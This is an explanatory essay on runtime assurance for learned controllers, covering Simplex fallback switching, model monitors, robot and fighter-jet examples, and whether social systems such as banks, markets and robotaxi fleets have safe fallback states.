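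The module has to act early, because the advanced controller may keep heading for the edge of the set while the module is still responding. It needs

distance to the edge > fastest possible approach × (time to detect + time to decide + time to switch).

In a digital controller, all three can happen within one time step, so Mehmood and colleagues multiply the fastest possible change by the length of a step. Their system returns control to the advanced controller only when the margin is several times that product, which keeps the system from switching back and forth.

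Suppose a car with a top speed of 20 m/s is heading for a wall, and its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². From a speed of v, it needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 metres at top speed. The car is in the recoverable set if the wall is at least this stopping distance away, and its margin is the remaining distance. At a steady 20 m/s, the margin shrinks by 20 metres every second. If the car is still accelerating, the margin shrinks faster because the stopping distance grows too. With acceleration of up to 3 m/s², the fastest rate is 20 × (1 + 3/5) = 32 metres per second. If detecting, deciding and applying the brakes take half a second, the module needs a margin of 16 metres, so at top speed it has to switch 56 metres from the wall. If they take two seconds, it has to switch at 104 metres.

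### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force had begun installing in 2014, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

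Hobbs and colleagues use Auto GCAS as their main example. The pilot is the advanced controller, and the baseline controller performs a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the manoeuvre began now, and it intervenes when that path would enter a safety buffer around the terrain.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. The designers concluded from this that an intervention wouldn't count as a nuisance if it came in the last 1.5 seconds before a crash became unavoidable. They could wait that long because they knew very accurately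 how an F-16 responds to a 5g pull.

### Checking the fallback at run time

Auto GCAS flies the same manoeuvre every time, so engineers could verify it in advance. Many good fallback controllers are too complex for that. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) instead have the system check each fallback plan just before it might be needed.

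At every step, the advanced controller proposes a command, and the baseline controller proposes a plan that starts with that command and is then meant to bring the system to safety. For example, a car's plan might be to accelerate for one more step, then pull over and stop. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, including while the car stays parked indefinitely, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module continues with the last plan that passed. So if the first stored plan is safe and the check is correct, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose.

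In one test, neural networks steered 15 simulated F-16s across a circle from different sides. Two of the aircraft collided when the checks were off, but all 15 got across and stayed 1,500 feet apart when they were on.

### Learned controllers on real robots

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues were one of two groups that published tests on physical machines in 2026. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, they used a neural network to balance an upright pendulum, with a monitor that checked the pendulum's state every 2 milliseconds. When a push was about to make the pendulum unstable, the baseline controller took over and steadied it. The full loop through the neural network took up to 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4 milliseconds available. The group also built a rover that drives along a corridor, and threw a cardboard box in front of it. The monitor triggered a stop within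 100 milliseconds, in which the rover could travel 30 centimetres at its top speed of about 3 metres per second.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They reversed the advanced controller's steering to see whether the fallback would catch the error. The decision module predicted where the robot would be a short time later and switched if the baseline controller couldn't recover from there. In simulations that used the same equations as the safety analysis, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs, but the physical robot did much worse.

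| How far ahead the module looked | Largest deviation of the physical robot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.68 m |

The equations had left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Jäger and colleagues made up for this by having the module look further ahead and switch sooner, but they found how far ahead to look by trial and error, so the proof doesn't cover that choice. They then let a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot around an urban track, with the module looking 0.6 seconds ahead. Over three runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres from its path, and the fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most.

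### Watching the state and watching the model

The delivery robot's model was wrong from the start, but a model can also become wrong later, and an ordinary Simplex monitor won't detect the change. Suppose rain reduces the car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², while its sensors still measure speed and distance correctly. At top speed, the car now needs 60 metres to stop, including the 10 metres it covers in the half-second before the brakes act. The module still switches at 56 metres from the wall. Between 60 and 56 metres, it treats the car as safe although the car can no longer stop in time, and the car hits the wall at about 20 kilometres an hour.

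An ordinary Simplex monitor watches the state and relies on a model of the plant to decide which states are recoverable. If the model is out of date, the recoverable set is wrong too. Black-Box Simplex checks plans at run time, but this doesn't solve the problem because it simulates them with the same model. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their Black-Box method needs an accurate model. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want the run-time monitor to check the proof's assumptions as well as the state. In the toll city, a state monitor would watch the queue on the hospital road, while a model monitor would test whether a 10% rise in the toll still cuts trips by 2 to 4%.

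A model monitor is especially important when people are part of the system being controlled. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car turning left across traffic. The car can wait, creep forward or accelerate, and its choice affects what other drivers do and therefore how much room it has to recover. If those drivers become less willing to brake for it, the recoverable set shrinks even though the car hasn't changed.

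The Simplex guarantee depends on how well the baseline controller can recover and how fast the margin can shrink. It still holds if an outdated assumption only makes the advanced controller less efficient.

### Three remedies and their costs

One remedy is a baseline controller that needs weaker assumptions. For example, a lane of deep gravel on a steep mountain road can stop a lorry even if its brakes have failed. Nobody has to detect the brake failure in advance, as long as the driver notices in time that the lorry is going too fast. The drawbacks arise mainly when the fallback takes over, including after false alarms. The fallback may also be able to recover from fewer states, just as a lorry can stop this way only where there is a gravel lane.

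Another approach is to compute the recoverable set for the worst case over many models. If the car has to be safe on anything from dry road to packed snow, where it can brake and accelerate at only 2 m/s², it has to switch 120 metres from the wall instead of 56. To keep switching at 56 metres, it would have to lower its top speed from 20 to 13 m/s. It has to switch earlier or drive slower even on dry roads, but it doesn't have to detect snow, and the state monitor still has half a second to respond.

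The system can regain some of the lost performance if it knows which conditions apply. Jäger and colleagues computed a separate recoverable set for each range of bends in the path, and the robot used only the sets for the bends just ahead. The range of models also has to be wide enough. Nesti and colleagues varied the parameters of their pendulum model by 5% and found no state wrongly marked as recoverable, but they note that sampling can't rule out such states. In the car example, rain cut the braking by 20%, which a 5% range would not cover.

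The third remedy is a separate monitor that checks the model. ModelPlex derives this monitor automatically from the verified model and proves that the monitor is correct. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the monitor checks whether the model allows the step from each measurement to the next. For example, if the car is braking fully from 20 metres per second, its speed a tenth of a second later should be 19.5. A reading of 19.6 would show that the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, if the sensor is accurate enough. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) contrasts this with Simplex monitors, which check only that the controls are safe. Engineers can also use ModelPlex before launch, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) did to find disagreements between a simulated self-driving car and its formal model.

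A model monitor barely reduces performance while the model is right, but it has to be fast. The system can discard a bad command before carrying it out, but it can measure a violation of the model only after the violation has happened. *Verified Runtime Validation* finds that the system could still recover, according to the model, if the fallback acted as soon as the violation began. The car can't meet that condition, because the monitor can detect weak brakes only when the car brakes hard, and by then it has 46 metres left and needs 50. Braking gently beforehand wouldn't reveal the problem, since wet tyres grip well enough for that. The monitor would need other evidence, such as a rain sensor's reading. Zheng and colleagues suggest tightening the limits on the advanced controller as uncertainty grows, which could slow the car when rain starts.

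The timing condition also applies to the toll city's model, but the city needs weeks of data to show that drivers have changed, whereas two measurements can show that a brake is weak. If drivers' response to a 10% toll rise drifts upwards by 0.05 percentage points a day, as in the earlier example, it grows from 3% to about 8.3% in the roughly 106 days the city needs (75 to detect the drift and 31 for everything else). For the guarantee to hold throughout, the proof would have to allow responses of up to 8.3% instead of 4%. If the drift were ten times slower, a limit of about 4.9% would be enough, even though detection would take much longer.

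This calculation needs a limit on how fast the change can happen. Engineers can work out that limit for a car from its engine and brakes, but nobody knows it for drivers, whose response might drop from 3% to 1% overnight. If that happened, no model monitor could protect the city in time. The city would have to include a 1% response in the proof from the start, or use a fallback that works however drivers respond to toll changes. With such a fallback, the state monitor could react to a growing queue, and the slower model monitor would mainly be used to decide whether the AI system may return. To qualify, the old price list would still have to clear the queue before an ambulance got stuck, even though it never changes the tolls.

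## Whether social systems have a safe state to return to

The toll city's fallback is the price list it used before the AI system. Restoring it takes a minute, but that helps only if the old prices still keep the hospital road clear. In a Simplex design, the baseline controller has to work from every recoverable state, and there are reasons to doubt that a society has anything like that. The argument has five premises:

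1. No baseline policy keeps a society safe whatever has happened before.
2. Nobody can tell in time whether a society is still in a recoverable state.
3. Some changes in trust, norms and institutions don't reverse.
4. Withdrawing a system that people rely on is itself a shock.
5. People respond to the rule for switching as well as to the system.

### When a system makes its own fallback unsafe

Suppose the hospital road stays clear if at most 52,000 cars a day cross the bridge. Before launch, 50,000 crossed at the old prices, so the price list was safe. The AI system then keeps traffic flowing so well that people move to homes across the river. After three years, 55,000 cars a day would cross at the old prices, so the same list is no longer a safe fallback.

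The best objection is that no controller works regardless of what happened before it took over. Brakes can't save a car that is too close to a wall. Simplex requires the fallback to work only from the recoverable states, and only for the specification in the proof. The city needs a policy that gets ambulances through, which is much easier than keeping a society safe in general. It could reserve an ambulance lane on both approach roads, which would work no matter how many people had moved, as long as drivers kept out of it.

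This objection seems right for narrow specifications, but it fails for a goal as broad as keeping people in control of their government, because nobody has a baseline policy for that. Even in the toll city, the fallback relies on its own assumptions about people, which the city also has to monitor. A hold-out group that pays the old price can show how its members respond to that price, but not how bad traffic would be if everyone paid it.

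### A sound bank can fail within days

The state of a society includes what people expect each other to do, which is much harder to measure than the speed and distance a car's controller measures. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, Diamond and Dybvig (1983) showed that whether a bank suffers a run can depend on whether depositors expect each other to withdraw.

In their model, a bank invests its deposits for two periods. Each dollar returns R dollars if the bank leaves it invested for both, but only the original dollar if the bank cashes it in after one. Some depositors find that they need their money after the first period, and the others can wait. The bank promises r₁ per dollar, which is more than 1, to anyone who withdraws early, and pays people in the order they arrive until it runs out. If a fraction f of deposits leaves early, people who wait receive, per dollar,

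R(1 − r₁f)/(1 − f).

Suppose everyone deposits $100, R is 1.5, r₁ is 1.2, and a quarter of depositors need their money early. If only they withdraw early, each gets $120 and everyone else gets $140 later, so waiting makes sense for the others. But if more than half withdraw early, people who wait get less than $120. Anyone who expects that has a reason to withdraw early too. If everyone does, the bank cashes in all its investments, pays five-sixths of its depositors and has nothing left for the rest.

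The same bank, with the same investments, can keep its depositors or suffer a run. Diamond and Dybvig note that a bad earnings report, a run on another bank or even sunspots could tip depositors into a panic, so a supervisor with perfect knowledge of the bank's accounts couldn't tell whether it was in a recoverable state. There may also be very little time to respond. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023), Silicon Valley Bank lost 25% of its deposits on 9 March 2023 and expected to lose another 62% the next day.

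However, a well-designed fallback can remove the need to know what people expect. Suppose the bank announces that it will stop paying out once 40% of deposits have left. People who wait will then get at least $130, whatever the others do, so nobody who can wait gains by running. In the model, the run never starts and the bank never has to use the rule. But the rule works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people will need their money. If 45% need it in a bad year, one in nine of them can't get it.

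Deposit insurance removes the reason to run even when that number varies, because the government guarantees the payments and can raise taxes to honour them. But the model leaves out risky investments, and insured depositors have little reason to care what risks their bank takes. In *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banks less stable, especially where institutions were weak. Coverage is also limited, and only 6% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were insured. The Federal Reserve created an emergency lending programme on 12 March to limit contagion, and about $74 billion in loans was outstanding by 19 April (US Government Accountability Office, 2023).

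### Losses that a switch can't undo

If a run forces a bank to cash in for $100 an investment that would have grown to $150, calming depositors the next day doesn't recover the other $50. Diamond and Dybvig argue that most of the damage from bank runs comes from recalled loans and interrupted production. Trust may also be slow to recover. If a blocked road keeps making ambulances late, residents may start driving sick relatives to hospital themselves, and some may continue for years after the road clears.

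But a safe state can differ from the old one. A car that brakes in time is safe even though it stops somewhere it has never been. Likewise, the city can be safe while drivers still know the back streets, as long as ambulances can get through.

Lasting changes matter only if they would stop the fallback from working. In the toll city, these might include closing a ferry, laying off the traffic officers or letting thousands of new homes depend on the bridge. The city could list such changes before launch and check for them, which is easier than measuring trust.

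### What happened when Waymo's cars stopped

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests came faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion.

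Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was 40 minutes late. (SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts stoppages, not cars.)

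Waiting for advice may be a reasonable fallback for one car, but it can fail when hundreds of cars need advice at once. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it had per car, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars share 20 operators, and each answer takes a minute. On a normal day, each car asks about once an hour and the operators keep up. During a power cut, each car needs help again after ten minutes of driving. The operators can answer only 20 requests a minute, so at any moment about 200 cars are driving, 20 are getting an answer and the other 580 are waiting in the road.

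When a driverless car can't continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that stopping in a live traffic lane shouldn't qualify. He also points out that some robotaxis blocked others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. A fallback that engineers have verified for one car may therefore be unsafe for a fleet.

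The power cut shows what can happen when many machines stop at once, though it was not a change in how people respond to Waymo. The European Central Bank relaxed its capital rules in 2020 partly for fear of a similar shock, since enforcing them could have pushed banks to stop trading.

Other withdrawals go smoothly. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes one. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused its freeway rides in every market. It had offered them in only five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo kept running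 on city streets, so passengers lost a faster route but still had other ways to travel.

The harm from withdrawal therefore depends on how much people rely on the system and what else they can use. The freeway case is less reassuring about detection, because similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, almost six months before the ban.

### When people rush to beat the switch

A stock-market circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far. China introduced one for its whole market on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m., and the fall reached 7% less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, the market hit the first limit at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after the restart. Regulators suspended the rule the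 next day.

Traders may have made the halts more likely by selling early, before a halt could stop them. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues) found partial support for it in second-by-second data. As the index neared a limit, ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall stayed about the same, but sudden price jumps became more likely and demand for immediate trading rose. In an earlier period with a similarly large market move but no circuit breaker, closeness to the same level had no significant effect on jumps. This is fairly good evidence, although the circuit breaker lasted only four trading days.

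*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found a magnet effect in a theoretical model, and American data supported the model's predictions. The data covered trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). Volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached its limit. That alone could just mean that turbulent markets get closer to the limit, so the Chinese comparison is important.

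Some limits calm trading as prices approach them instead of setting off a rush. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*, a 2018 study, found this for daily limits on individual shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2000 to 2011. One possible reason for the difference is that traders facing a limit on one share can still sell others, while a halt of the whole market prevents them from selling anything.

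The people who run a system may also respond to the switching rule. Money market funds invest in short-term debt and let investors withdraw at short notice. In 2014, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that let a fund charge investors a fee to withdraw, or temporarily stop them from withdrawing, if its liquid assets fell below 30% (*Statement on the Adoption of Money Market Fund Reforms*). Li, Li and colleagues (2021) found that such restrictions made the run of March 2020 worse (*Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) notes that the rule probably also encouraged managers to sell other assets at bad prices to stay above the threshold. The SEC (2023) then removed the funds' power to suspend withdrawals in this way.

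In the toll city, drivers who prefer the old prices might try to trigger the fallback. The operator might try to prevent this by avoiding large toll changes whenever the measured response was close to the edge of the envelope. The measurements would then be less informative when the city most needed them.

A better rule can reduce these problems. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* calculates that halts triggered by volatility cause a weaker magnet effect than halts triggered by price. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, describes ways to charge investors for withdrawing that make funds less vulnerable without causing a rush.

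In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the prospect of a halt prevents the run because patient depositors get $130 or more by waiting, compared with $120 for those who run. In China, by contrast, a trader who waited could be stuck with falling shares. An operator should therefore expect a rush if people still using the system when it switches off will be worse off than those who left early.

### The case that most systems can fall back safely

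One argument for social fallbacks is that most AI systems control only a small part of a society, such as a bridge's tolls, a bank's loan approvals, or some of a city's taxis. If one fails, people can usually go back to the previous process or use a competitor.

Existing institutions also act as baseline controllers. When San Francisco's lights went out, police directed traffic. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, a deposit insurer and a central bank were already in place to limit the damage. These institutions have no formal proof of safety, but their staff can improvise, so they don't depend on one precise model of how people behave. Diamond and Dybvig wrote in 1983 that such institutions had prevented bank runs in the United States since the 1930s. Requiring an exact recoverable set for society would rule out most of the arrangements people already rely on to protect their money and lives.

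This argument is strong for systems that are small compared with their alternatives, but it weakens as they grow. Waymo could pause its freeway rides easily because most people travelled in other ways. If robotaxis carried most commuters and many ordinary taxi firms had closed, the same pause could bring a city to a standstill. Several operators may also rely on the same institution. A police force that can direct traffic at 20 junctions is a good fallback for one toll system, but not for ten that fail on the same day. Somebody has to add up the demands that all the operators would place on the institution, since an operator that verifies only its own system won't.

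### Designing a fallback for people

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a system's authority should expire unless somebody renews it, so that nobody has to prove danger before withdrawing the system. California's freeway ban has a similar effect, because it lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems. But renewal decisions depend on the available evidence, and a 30-day licence would usually expire before CUSUM detected a drop in drivers' response from 3% to 1%. Expiry also requires a working alternative. If the city has come to depend on the system, officials may renew the licence regardless of the evidence.

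Limits on irreversible actions keep the fallback available. For example, a bank that suspends withdrawals stops cashing in long-term investments, but depositors who need their money can't get it. The toll city could forbid the operator to dismantle the old payment system. These limits can still fail, because reversible actions can add up to an irreversible change. The city can reverse any single day's toll, but it can't easily remove the homes built across the river during three years of good traffic.

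In a staged rollout, the operator starts small and expands only if things go well. This works when problems at a small scale resemble those at a large one. Waymo says its system of asking humans for confirmation dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts. In the invented example, 20 helpers could just about have kept up with 200 cars, so a trial of that size would have looked like a success. Before each expansion, an operator should simulate the whole larger fleet asking for help at once.

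Gradual withdrawal avoids a sudden shock. During the power cut, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. In the toll city, phasing the system out evenly over 30 days would add as much harm as 15 more full days of operation. This would use up part of the harm budget, so the earlier limit of 10 minutes of ambulance delay a day would fall to about 8.3. Gradual withdrawal is a bad idea when the last people to leave lose the most, because announcing it could start a run.

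All these designs may need people who can take over. Smith cites a now-disbanded federal advisory committee's recommendation to study how a loss of skills or workers could affect evacuations and other emergencies. There must be enough staff for the worst day, and somebody has to pay them. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, but San Francisco officials told the company that moving disabled cars was not the city's job. SFCTA reports that in one case Waymo took almost an hour to respond to city staff.

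The toll city could practise by using the old price list on one ordinary weekday a month. This would keep its staff trained and might reveal that 55,000 cars now cross at the old prices. It wouldn't show how drivers would respond if the old prices came back for good.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Researchers disagree about whether the proofs that Dalrymple and colleagues propose could ever cover social settings. The critic Andrew Dickson argues that any proof will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and will probably hold only for short periods. Nora Ammann quotes him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where she defends the approach.

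Ammann replies that a model can be rough and still be sound. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. She also thinks short guarantees are useful, because a Simplex system needs only a guarantee that the backup can still recover after the next step or two. That argument works well for a robot but is less helpful for the toll city, which may need months to find out whether its fallback would still work.

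She concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers makes the total predictable. A large population alone doesn't make it predictable. If each of a bank's 10,000 depositors had an independent 25% chance of needing money, the share withdrawing would almost always be between 23% and 27%. But in a run, people withdraw because others do, and the share can reach 100%. The St. Louis Fed found that the most unusual feature of the runs of 2022 and 2023 was how closely connected or similar the banks' depositors were.

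In a comment on Ammann's post, another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, objects that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about AI in general when they argue that it is important. This objection is fair, and Ammann's own list of suitable uses, such as power grids and supply chains, leaves out most of social life. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of run-time monitoring, but says it would be "entirely pointless" if people really believed they had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, so it makes sense to believe the proof and still check the model.

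Another commenter asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original proposal, avoids that problem by restricting what an AI can do. For example, a machine that makes DNA could produce only sequences on an approved list, and proving that it does so requires no theory of human behaviour. The toll city could enforce a maximum toll in the same way. But the cap wouldn't guarantee that ambulances get through, since that still depends on how drivers behave.

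The bank model suggests another way to extend the approach to people. A very cautious model would assume that any depositor might withdraw at any time for any reason. Without insurance or a right to suspend payments, a simple deposit contract is then safe only if it pays no more than $100 to people who leave early. Diamond and Dybvig show that such a bank is useless, because its customers would do just as well holding the investments themselves. With a right to suspend payments, the bank can offer $120 and survive if depositors who can wait prefer $130 to $120. The proof then needs a much weaker assumption about people, and nobody has to predict what they will believe about each other. This seems more promising than modeling human psychology, but designers would have to find a suitable rule for each setting and test it, because a rule meant to calm people can fail, as China's did after four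 trading days.
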